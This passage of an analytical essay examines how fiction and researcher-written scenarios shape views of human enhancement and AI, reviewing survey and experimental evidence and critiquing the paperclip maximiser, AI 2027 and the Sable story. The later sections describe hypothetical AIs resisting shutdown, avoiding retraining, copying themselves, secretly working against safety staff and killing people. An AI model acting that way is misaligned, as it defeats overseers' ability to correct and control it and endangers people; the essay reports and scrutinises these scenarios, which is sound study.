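Political scientists and philosophers have argued about much smaller improvements, such as drugs that change personality and tests that let parents choose between embryos. Fukuyama (2002) starts *Our Posthuman Future* with two novels that he says defined the future for his generation. He thinks George Orwell's *1984* predicted the technology well but got the politics completely wrong, since personal computers helped to weaken tyrannies. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the government grows people in bottles, sorts them into castes and keeps them content with a drug. Fukuyama argues that "Huxley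 was right". He considers runaway nanotechnology one of the easier threats to deal with, because people take precautions against a machine that is obviously likely to kill them, whereas nobody in Huxley's world objects because nobody is in pain.

Fukuyama's main concern was political equality. People differ in strength, beauty and intelligence, but liberal democracies give them the same rights because they share something more important, a human nature. If technology changes that nature in some people, the reason for equal rights no longer obviously covers everyone. Thomas Jefferson wrote that most of mankind had not been born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few "booted and spurred" to ride them. Fukuyama asked what would happen to political rights once it became possible to breed people of both sorts. In one of his scenarios, the division comes from wealthy parents routinely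 choosing their children's genes, rather than from conquest by a superman, and anyone can guess a young person's class from their looks and intelligence.

Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, an article for *Foreign Policy*, applied the argument to the movement that wants to overcome human biological limits. He thought ordinary medicine was already moving in that direction, though he admitted that it was tempting to dismiss the movement's members as people who took science fiction too seriously. He added that good traits depend on bad ones. People who never felt jealousy, for example, would never feel love, so nobody could predict what else would change when they removed a fault. He also asked whether anyone could hold back if others moved ahead. This is a milder version of the Borg because the pressure to join comes from competition rather than force.

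Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, replied to Fukuyama that equality in a liberal democracy means equality under the law, which has never required equal abilities, and that the law could treat enhanced people in the same way. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) distinguished two meanings of dignity, a moral status that entitles someone to basic respect and the quality of being admirable, and argued that posthumans could have both. Fukuyama seemed to fear that giving full status to new kinds of person would take some away from infants, disabled people or the unenhanced. Bostrom replied that Western societies had already extended full status to women, non-white people and men without property, and that nobody else had lost theirs as a result.

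Bostrom also objected to the use of *Brave New World* as an argument against enhancement. The government in Huxley's novel has deliberately stunted most of its citizens, so they are not posthuman. The novel is therefore a warning about governments that decide what people may become, and Bostrom saw the broad bans that some critics of enhancement wanted as an example of this.

Fukuyama wanted national and international regulators who could tell good uses of biotechnology from bad ones, a more moderate proposal than a general ban.

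In 2002, the law professor George Annas and two colleagues predicted that posthumans would probably see ordinary humans as "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary humans might strike first. They wanted to treat all inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity. Bostrom, who quotes their prediction, answered that enhancement would probably produce a continuous range of people, overlapping with the unenhanced, rather than two species. He added that the tallest 90% of the population could already enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't, because laws and institutions hold societies together despite such differences.

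This argument is convincing for people who are taller, healthier or somewhat cleverer, but less so for very large differences, because laws work only while nobody is strong enough to ignore them. Bostrom's own upload is that strong. He accepted the point in 2005, when he wrote that anyone creating a being able to take over the planet would have to make sure it was humane and free of psychopathic tendencies. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how big the gap in ability will be and how suddenly it will appear.

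The line in "Space Seed" about ability and ambition is a claim about psychology that might be true, but the episode's writers invented both Khan's ability and his ambition, so his story can't settle whether enhanced people would be dangerous. *Star Trek* later told the opposite story. In a 1997 episode of *Deep Space Nine*, Julian Bashir, a kind and loyal doctor, turns out to have been enhanced as a child, which is illegal because the authorities fear another Khan. Anyone who finds the ban reasonable after watching Khan and cruel after watching Bashir is reacting to how the characters were written. The better arguments, about inherited competitiveness and the limits of law, don't depend on either character.

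The Borg come closer to supplying an argument, because they show that someone can be content with a change they would have fought beforehand. Seven of Nine's wish to return to the Borg is therefore poor evidence that they did her no harm. This is a reason to ask people first, which Bostrom also wanted, but it is not an objection to people joining their minds willingly.

### What the surveys measured

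A study published in 2025 found that people who watched a lot of science fiction were less wary of mind uploading, the opposite of what we would expect if posthuman villains turned audiences against enhancement. In February 2024 the researchers surveyed 1,015 American adults online, using quotas to match the population on age, sex, race, education, income and region. They asked how often people watched science fiction, how absorbed they became in it and how closely they followed science news. Respondents then rated their support for developing mind uploading from 0 to 4 and its likelihood from 0 to 3.

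Average support was 1.72, slightly towards opposition. Each step up the four-point scale of science-fiction viewing was associated with about 0.31 points more support, after adjusting for age, income, religion, politics and several other factors. Following science news had a stronger association, at 0.42 points per step. Absorption in the stories did not explain the extra support, though more absorbed viewers were slightly more likely to expect the technology to arrive.

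This is only a correlation, and people who like the idea of living in a computer may simply choose to watch more science fiction. The survey also did not ask which stories people had seen, so it could not distinguish fans of the *Black Mirror* episode in which two dead lovers reunite as uploads from fans of the one in which a man keeps uploaded minds as servants. The result is evidence against the idea that science fiction as a whole makes people hostile to uploading, but it is little help in judging the effect of villains. It also differs from Young and Carpenter's finding that the keenest viewers were more opposed to autonomous weapons, so any effect of the genre may depend on the technology.

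An experiment on nanotechnology for human enhancement comes closer to testing the effect of a frightening picture. Michael Cobb, who had earlier surveyed Americans about *Prey*, ran it with two colleagues from Arizona State University. *Survey*, NC State's announcement of the results, reports that the researchers divided 849 people into six groups. One group saw an unrealistic illustration of a tiny medical device. Two more groups saw the picture with a statement about what the technology could do. One of them read that it could restore sick people to health, and the other that it could make people faster, stronger and smarter. Another two groups got the picture, one of those statements and information about health risks. The last group got none of this.

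People supported the technology much more when it was described as a treatment than as an enhancement, and they were more willing to have health insurance pay for it. Information about risks raised support among people who had already heard of nanotechnology and lowered it slightly among those who hadn't.

The picture made no significant difference overall, but it alarmed people who had not heard of nanotechnology and made them less likely to support it. If the six groups were about equal, each had around 140 people, so a comparison of two groups could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The effect on newcomers was measured in even fewer people, and NC State does not report how large it was. The effect is still plausible, because newcomers, like McCray's father after reading *Prey*, had little other information about nanotechnology.

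## What audiences take from fiction about AI

The effect of films about AI is difficult to measure because most people saw AI in a film long before they used it. Researchers can't compare them with a group of otherwise similar people who have never heard of killer robots. They have surveyed large samples about what they watch and think, shown different films to different volunteers, and interviewed people at length about the future. Surveys reach the most people but provide the weakest evidence about cause and effect.

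### Surveys of people who chose their own films

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in the spring of 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender. About half of respondents ticked replacing human jobs as something AI could do, 44% ticked surveillance, and only 19% ticked taking over the world. Yet 43% associated AI on screen with killer robots, so at least 299 people made that association without saying that AI could take over the world.

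Nader and colleagues found that people who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe AI could take over the world. They found a link only when they asked whether entertainment depicts AI realistically. Of the 455 people who thought it did, 24% believed AI could take over, compared with 19% of the 175 who thought it did not. They report this difference as statistically significant, but chance alone would produce a gap that large between two such groups nearly one time in five. The significance may depend on including the many people who had no view about realism.

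The bigger differences were in attitudes other than fear. Among people who took a side, 83% of those who found the films realistic were optimistic about the future of AI, against 64% of those who did not. Those who found the films realistic were also much more likely to think they could feel affection for an AI, and less likely to think AI could replace human jobs. In a focus group held before the survey, the one participant who defended doomsday as realistic rejected the *Terminator* version. They expected an AI "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" to destroy the world while trying to optimise some product, a scenario close to Bostrom's solar-system calculator.

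These figures don't show that films changed anyone's mind, because the respondents, like Young and Carpenter's science-fiction fans, had chosen what to watch. Someone who already expects machines to take over may find *The Terminator* realistic for that reason. Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots* found that older adults who could recall more film robots were less anxious about robots, but this result has the same problem. The films may have reassured them, or people who are comfortable with machines may see more robot films and remember them better. Even if researchers adjust for age or income, they can't adjust for tastes they didn't measure.

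A panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, partly deals with this. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They scored support for AI from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. Then they checked whether, among people who started with similar views, those who watched more science fiction in March had changed their views more by the autumn.

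Support rose by just 0.02 points with each step up a four-level scale of viewing, so someone who watched nearly every day would score 0.06 points above someone who hardly ever did. Allowing for sampling error, the near-daily viewer's support is probably somewhere between 0.1 points lower and 0.2 points higher. Following technology news went with a larger rise in support, about 0.3 points over the same range.

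In March the researchers had also asked people for the first thing that came to mind about artificial intelligence. Eleven per cent mentioned science fiction, but only 35 of the 1,936 respondents named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Another 13% mentioned dangers, such as surveillance, lost jobs or a takeover, and 9% mentioned benefits. News stories from the period had the opposite balance, with 55% presenting AI as progress and 33% as a danger. Heavy viewers of science fiction were no more likely than others to mention dangers, although people who followed technology news were.

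Science fiction seemed to matter in combination with other habits. Among regular followers of technology news, keen science fiction viewers scored 2.89 on support for AI, compared with 2.30 for people who never watched it. But among keen viewers, those who often talked about technology scored 1.77, compared with 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that favourable news makes friendly robots seem plausible, while menacing robots give people more to talk about. However, they did not record which films people saw or what they said to each other, and these combinations together explained less than one per cent of the variation in people's answers.

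The panel is good evidence that ordinary viewing was not steadily turning Americans against AI in 2020, but much weaker evidence about films' earlier effects. By adjusting for people's views in March, the researchers also removed any effect that a lifetime of viewing had already had on those views. Gerbner called this slow effect cultivation. A question about "science fiction" also groups Data, the helpful android in *Star Trek*, with Skynet, so opposite effects could cancel out.

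### Letting chance choose the film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues avoided the problem of taste by assigning people to films at random. Twenty-nine people watched *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his service robot, and 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy from the same year about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. Nearly all the participants were students, and their average age was 21. The two groups found their films equally absorbing.

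Afterwards, the people who had seen the robot film felt they had a much clearer idea of what such robots could do for the elderly. The difference was one point on a five-point scale, and it was almost as large two weeks later. But they were not noticeably more willing to use a robot themselves or for a relative. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points, and with so few people the researchers could have missed a true effect of half a point in either direction.

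Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film increased acceptance indirectly, by giving viewers a clearer idea of the robots. People with a clearer idea were more likely to feel that the robots fitted their principles, and people who felt this were more willing to use them. But random assignment supports only the first step, from the film to the clearer idea. People who already liked the thought of a robot carer might well score high on both fit and willingness whatever film they saw. The researchers also suggest that understanding a technology better can put some people off it, which would explain why the film had no overall effect. They acknowledge that a film about dangerous machines might have had a different result.

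The best experiments on frightening stories concern politics, not AI. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) tested the effects of *The Hunger Games*, in which a wealthy capital makes children from poorer districts fight to the death on television until the districts rebel. Across three experiments with nearly 1,000 people, some participants read a short passage from the novel and watched scenes from the film. They then rated from 0 to 100 how justified various actions are against a government that people see as unjust.

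Across the three experiments combined, people who had seen *The Hunger Games* gave armed rebellion an average rating of 27, compared with 20 among people who had seen nothing. For violent protest, the averages were 27 and 21. Ratings for civil disobedience hardly differed. A few minutes of fiction had slightly raised the ratings for violence, but the average ratings in both groups were still much closer to "never justifiable" than to "always". *Divergent*, another series about young people resisting an oppressive society, had similar effects in the first experiment.

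Violence on screen alone was apparently not enough. In the second experiment, a group that watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films showed no significant increase. In the third, Jones and Paris showed one group real news reports and footage of the Thai protests of 2013 and 2014, including tear gas and bloody injuries. They wrote in Good Authority that the news had little effect, while the fiction again made people readier to justify violence. The figures for the third experiment are less decisive. The *Hunger Games* group rated violent protest and armed rebellion six or seven points higher than the news group did, but only about five points higher than people who had seen nothing, and that smaller gap could be due to chance. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which check for a change only in the expected direction and so make it easier to find one.

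The experiments found no sign that the stories made people cynical or passive. Average trust in politicians was 39 out of 100 after *The Hunger Games* and 37 without it, and people did not feel less able to influence politics. This matters for AI because critics often fear that gloomy stories make audiences give up. The stories did change people's views of the remedy, and they might do so without making people think the hazard any more likely. The equivalent for AI would be viewers of *Terminator 2* becoming more willing to approve of blowing up a laboratory, but the experiments did not test this.

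### Sixty students imagine the future

Interviews can show how people use a film once they know its plot, but they cannot measure the size of an effect. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 in Budapest. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They excluded STEM students and anyone who worked in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

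The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. Surveys tend to mix up what people can imagine with what they expect, but someone may be able to describe a robot uprising in detail and still think it will never happen.

Students found it easy to describe bad futures, including robot dictatorships, civil wars between humans and machines, and people with nothing useful left to do, as in the animated film *WALL-E*. One said, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague. They mentioned better healthcare and education, and robots that would cook, clean and wash the dishes. One student's ideal future had robot vacuum cleaners and voice-controlled lights, which already existed. The students could name very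 few films to help them describe a good future, though some borrowed the pleasant scenes that come before things go wrong.

Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They define it as a tendency to imagine and describe bad futures with AI more vividly and in more detail than good ones. They think it arises because popular culture, especially science fiction, supplies plenty of narrative templates for disaster and hardly any for success. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to imagine. Fewer said the good one was, and some of them explained that they wanted it to come true, so they may have been describing a hope rather than what was easier to imagine.

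The evidence is convincing that these students found bad futures easier to describe than good ones, but it is less certain that films are the reason. One student remarked that a future in which everybody is happy has less potential for drama, and that may be true of any subject. Researchers could test this by asking the same students to describe good and bad futures of something Hollywood ignores, such as pensions. If the students also found the bad future of pensions much easier to describe, films about robots could not be the main reason.

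Few students took the films as forecasts. Two regarded science fiction as highly realistic and six as entirely unrealistic. Most of the others thought it exaggerated real problems and that a milder version might happen. They could take worries about control and dependence seriously while dismissing the robot war. They also tended to put the worst futures 100 to 200 years away, about a century or more after the latest date Vinge had thought likely for superhuman intelligence. A few had become more hopeful about AI because the films seemed so unfair to it.

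In the first set of interviews, several students had used nothing more advanced than Siri, which they did not consider real AI, and films were often their main source of ideas. By the second set, many had used ChatGPT or Midjourney, which makes pictures from written descriptions. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Almost nobody still assumed that AI could never be creative. Some thought that using AI had shown them how much the films exaggerated, but others wondered what might follow if a machine could already talk so fluently. The second 30 students were different people, and the news had also changed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from using the technology.

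Using AI also helped somewhat with the good futures, but mostly by suggesting slightly better versions of existing products. Vicsek and Pinter think this has political consequences, because people who cannot describe a future they want can only argue about what to prevent. They recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to find the steps that would lead to it. They also warn that the results could easily reflect the wishes of rich countries or technology companies.

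Their other worry is that dramatic, distant dangers draw attention away from nearer ones. Whether this worry is justified depends on how distant the dramatic dangers are, which interviews with students cannot establish. If a takeover is possible much sooner than the students thought, their assumption that it is a century or two away would be the more serious mistake.

### Fear or shorthand?

Fiction does not seem to simply frighten people. Most of the evidence suggests that keen viewers are no more opposed to AI than others, and that people can bring up *The Terminator* without believing in it. In the American panel, people whose first thought about AI was a film were no less supportive of it than anyone else. In Budapest, 50 of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being asked about it, but usually to illustrate a point. About a third used a title as shorthand, expecting the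 interviewer to fill in the rest.

Vicsek and Pinter take the idea of shorthand from Hughes and Kitzinger, who had noticed the same habit in British focus groups on new technologies. Kitzinger later objected to people who use science fiction to explain away the public's concerns about risk. Her objection also applies to McNeal's complaint about "killer robots", since someone who mentions a film may have a good reason to worry and be using the title to save time.

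Politicians also use fiction about AI to express their worries. When the New York police acquired robotic dogs in 2020, city council members who denounced the decision said the dogs resembled the machines that hunt people in "Metalhead", an episode of *Black Mirror*. Whether or not they expected the dogs to hunt New Yorkers, the comparison let them express a worry about police power in a way people would easily understand. Nader and colleagues report that the police contract ended in April 2021.

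But people who use a film knowingly can still be influenced by it. Labelling a story as fiction made little difference to Green and Brock's readers. Eight of the Budapest students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of the eight brought it up anyway. Even someone who thinks a milder version of the plot might happen is starting from the plot, which is the habit Yudkowsky objected to.

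Fiction may still make some people more afraid of AI. In Young and Carpenter's study, the most devoted science fiction fans were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and keen viewers in the American panel became less favourable towards AI if they also talked about technology a lot. For most people, though, films probably influence which futures they can describe more than they cause fear. The evidence against widespread fear is fairly strong because it includes a national panel, but the evidence about imagination rests mainly on 60 students in one city.

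### How to measure the effect

Most of the experimental evidence and all of the Budapest interviews came from students, and young, educated people may be less afraid of AI than others. Nearly every result also depends on what people said about themselves, often right after watching a single film or a few scenes. A better study would have to be much larger and last much longer.

By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/*d*<sup>2</sup> people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them. Here *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If a year of films shifted opinion by a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 1,600 people per group. Appel and colleagues had fewer than 30 in each group, so they could reliably detect only an effect more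 than seven times that size.

Researchers could offer several thousand adults a free film subscription for a year and randomly assign which films each person gets. One group would receive films about menacing AI, another films about friendly AI, and a third equally gripping films with no AI in them. A fourth could get non-fiction warnings about extinction, to show what a story adds to an argument. Some people would never watch the films, so the researchers would have to compare everyone who received each offer, whether or not they used it, to keep differences in taste from biasing the results.

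The researchers should put the questions in a general survey about technology, so that participants don't guess the study's purpose, and repeat them a year after the subscriptions end. They should ask separately what might go wrong, why, how likely it is and what people should do about it. They should also ask participants to describe a good future and a bad one, and record what participants do, such as signing a petition or using an AI assistant.

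A trial that lasts for months is feasible. PsyPost's *Reading The Hunger Games can reduce prejudice and promote collective action* describes one in which researchers randomly assigned 89 Italian high school students to two groups. One group read the *Hunger Games* books during the school year and met to discuss them, while the other did neither. This design could not separate the effect of reading the books from the effect of discussing them, so a study of AI films should avoid organised discussion or give it to every group.

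Even the larger study would measure only how an extra year of films affects people who already know the famous plots. One of the Budapest students said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." The study could not show how growing up with those plots has affected people, because there would be no comparison group that had grown up without them.

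## Warning stories written by AI researchers

Some AI researchers have written their own stories to explain how superintelligence could kill everyone. The three best-known are about a machine that turns the world into paperclips, an AI race between America and China that gets out of control, and an AI named Sable that spreads a cancer-causing virus. Unlike *The Terminator*, these stories are meant to make an argument, so a reader can remove the invented details and check whether the argument still holds.

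### What AI researchers read

Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading for a pilot study, *What AI researchers read*. They found that literature played a part in the researchers' choice of field and research topics, their bonds with colleagues, and how they explained their work, thought about ethics, and pictured the societies their work might lead to.

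Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, gives examples of how fiction has influenced researchers. One researcher wanted to become an expert in cognitive robotics largely because of Asimov's robot stories. Another said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface, though it had not given them their ideas about networks. A third, who works on computers that respond to emotion, credited Agatha Christie with improving her understanding of people. One large research centre has named two communal areas after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a hint that she should read them.

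Dillon thinks direct influence, where someone builds what a novelist imagined, is very rare and that many famous examples of it are wrong. For example, Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a magazine, not in a story. His fictional space elevator did lead the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to spend six months trying to design one with scientists at a national laboratory, but they failed. Twenty interviews can show what kinds of influence exist, but not how common they are.

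Dillon cites evidence that Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* influenced research on virtual reality, and Bostrom cited Vinge's essay on the Singularity. Yudkowsky has written that he first came across the Singularity as a teenager, in a collection of Vinge's stories, and decided to devote his life to it. The origin of his interest has no bearing on whether his conclusions are right.

### The paperclip maximiser

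In a 2003 paper on the ethics of AI, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the story starts with an AI that manages a factory. It acquires more metal and power to make more paperclips, and it stops its owners from switching it off because that would mean fewer paperclips. It could also use the atoms in human bodies.

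The paperclips are an invented detail and could be any dull product. The story illustrates two general claims. The first is that a machine can be extremely intelligent and still have a goal that people find worthless, because being good at reaching goals is different from choosing good ones. The second is that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Getting money and materials and staying switched on would help a machine make paperclips, cure cancer or prove theorems.

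Like the paperclip maximiser, Skynet resists its operators when they try to switch it off, but Skynet does so to save itself. The maximiser would melt itself down if that produced the most paperclips. People could not make peace with it, because it has no quarrel with them to settle.

A sensible-looking limit on an AI's goal may not be enough to make it safe. Bostrom considered an AI told to make a million paperclips and then stop. It could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep building better equipment to check. More careful instructions might solve that problem.

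The paperclip story is less convincing about where the machine's goal would come from. Companies pretrain language models on a huge body of text and then adjust their behaviour in post-training, and nobody writes a single goal into them at any stage. Yudkowsky has said that he meant his paperclip example to describe a different failure, in which developers ask for something reasonable but training produces a machine that cares about something nobody chose, such as tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips. This version fits modern AI better, but neither version gives a probability for the failure it describes.

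News reports rarely have room for the reasoning behind these stories. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press story, covers the paperclip thought experiment in half a sentence, about AI transforming "all of Earth into paper clip factories", and without the reasoning the scenario sounds less plausible than *The Terminator*.

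### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the far more detailed *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AIs to speed up its own research, so each model helps build the next. China steals one of the models and gives it to OpenBrain's rival, DeepCent. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain has a model, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human, and the company's safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. With DeepCent only months behind, the people in charge have to decide whether to slow down.

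"AI 2027" has two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down and builds models whose reasoning people can read, and the United States and China eventually make a deal. In the other, OpenBrain does not slow down. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and governments come to rely on it. In 2030 the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

*AI 2027* invents the company names, the theft, the dates and the weapons. It claims that once AI does most AI research, progress may become too fast for people to check what their systems are trying to do, and that competition will discourage anyone from pausing to check. OpenBrain trained Agent-4 by rewarding it for getting research done, so that is roughly what it cares about, and people eventually get in the way. There is no robot war, because people have already handed over most of what the AI needs. Congress does something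 similar for Skynet in *Terminator 2*.

The linguist Emily Bender called the story "Big Tech fan fiction" and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. It is fiction, as Marcus says, but unlike most fiction it includes figures for company revenues, electricity use and coding ability that readers can compare with what happened.

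### Sable and the alien birds

Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares. Yudkowsky is the founder and Soares the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The middle of the book is a story, although Yudkowsky had warned against reasoning from fictional evidence in 2007. In the story, a company called Galvanic sets its new AI, Sable, to work on difficult mathematics. Sable realises that further training would change what it cares about, and it finds ways to avoid this. It copies itself onto other computers, obtains money and human helpers, and releases a virus that gives people cancer. Doctors need AI to find treatments, so people give AI more computers and laboratories, until Sable no longer needs people.

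The virus and the company are invented, and the authors present the story as only one way things could go. They claim more generally that developers cannot choose what the AIs they train end up wanting, and that an AI much cleverer than humanity would get what it wanted. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, quote a similar warning from MIRI that extinction might come "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations". Sable has no lasting use for people, unlike Khan, who wants to rule them, and the Borg, who want to absorb them.

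The book also contains several parables. A review in The Spectator Australia describes six pages about alien birds that keep stones in their nests, which explain how an intelligent being might have values that seem pointless to us. It also describes a scene in which Aztecs confidently await the Spanish without knowing that guns exist. The reviewer noticed that sceptics in these stories tend to scoff at a wiser, more worried character shortly before dying horribly. The review was published in London as *The end is nigh* (James Ball, 2025), with a subheading that called the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis and bad geopolitical assessment".

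The complaint about the sceptics is a good one. The Aztecs did face weapons they had never seen, so that parable at least reminds readers that such things happen. But Yudkowsky and Soares decided which of their invented characters would turn out to be right, just as the writers of *Star Trek* decided how Khan would behave. Readers who come away convinced should ask whether they were persuaded by the deaths in the stories or by the arguments in the rest of the book.

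### Ten likely steps

A detailed forecast can be unlikely as a whole even when each step in it is likely. Suppose that a story needs ten things to happen, that each has a 90% chance, and that they are independent, meaning that one happening makes the others no more or less likely. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all ten falls to about 11%.

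People tend to find a story more believable when it has more details, although adding details makes it less probable. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional analysts at a forecasting conference to estimate the chances of events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although the second event cannot happen without the first. The invasion supplied a reason for suspending relations, which made the combination seem more likely to the analysts. Yudkowsky described this experiment himself in 2007.

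The figure of 35% assumes that the steps are independent, which is rarely true in a plot. For example, an AI that can do all of a company's programming is more likely than a weaker one to be good at research. If the ten steps always happened together, the chance of all ten would be 90%. If some steps made others less likely, it could be as low as zero. Multiplying the probabilities is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't give the real probability of *AI 2027*.

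Scenario writers also reply that they describe one path among many. If there were twenty independent routes to the same disaster, each with only a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their forecast to predicting that an ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, which anyone can do even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go.

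The reply works only to the extent that the routes are independent. If all twenty require somebody to build a misaligned superintelligence first, and that has a 50% chance, then the total falls from 64% to 32%, and adding more routes can never raise it above 50%. The ice cube comparison is also generous, because people have often seen ice melt and nobody has observed a superintelligence. The dispute is over whether the ending is that certain, which the details of Sable's crimes can't settle.

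In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to identify the premises behind 1,943 conclusions about AI in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. Pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 premises on average, and optimistic ones on 5.47. If every premise were independent and 90% likely to be true, the average pessimistic argument would be 54% likely to hold and the average optimistic one 56%, so the difference in number matters little. How the premises fit together matters more. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the risks are overstated, gave three parallel arguments for his conclusion, so if one failed, the others could still support it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that nobody can control superintelligence permanently, made a single long argument.

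Koçak and colleagues found that the two sides' disagreements about existential risk were mostly about causes and forecasts, not values or current facts. This supports the other defence of scenarios, that they expose assumptions. Someone who says only that AI is dangerous gives an opponent little to disagree with. *AI 2027* specifies when AI takes over programming, whether anyone notices that Agent-4 is disloyal, and what the government does about it, and a reader can object to each of these separately.

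### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* puts the decisive events in 2027 because its authors thought that was the single most likely year, though they considered a later date somewhat more likely than not. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the things they could measure was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that speed, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. In July they raised the figure to about 75%.

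By then they had already changed their forecasts more than once. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that by late 2029 a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than give up using AI for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his date to mid-2028, partly because the length of programming task AI could handle seemed to be doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half as he had previously estimated. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) brought the dates slightly closer again in August.

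The largest change came in November. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds of it arriving before 2029.

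The 75% and the five months do not contradict each other, because a forecast can be behind on average but ahead on its most important measure. But the November change depends heavily on METR's estimate, and METR said it would not be surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecasters also published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review found that *AI 2027* was largely correct about the revenue of leading companies, spending on data centres, electricity use, coding and hacking. It was much less accurate about how society, the wider economy and regulators would respond. This is roughly what one would expect if its writers knew AI well and had to make up more of the rest. The successes make it harder to dismiss the scenario as fan fiction, but they all concern its early chapters,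 and correct forecasts of things like data-centre spending cannot show that an AI like Agent-4 would turn on people.

### A resignation in September

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI for three years. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

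*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives Coxon's reasons for quitting in more detail. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers could see the dangers but continued because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also said that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

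The science writer Philip Ball, who more than twenty years earlier had traced the alarm over grey goo to Bill Joy's essay, was unimpressed. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Philip Ball (2026) accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but objected that people asked them so few questions. When CNN invited Coxon to explain how extinction would happen, he pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had hacked another company's systems. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked Coxon whether that was all he had. He also objected that no one seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his 10%.

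A month later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argued more broadly that the AI industry had set the terms of the debate by "capitalising on a long cultural history of narratives about 'intelligent machines'", together with a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He thought people had heard such stories for so long that they were ready to believe the next one, and that the companies had promoted theirs so successfully that they now seemed to believe it themselves.

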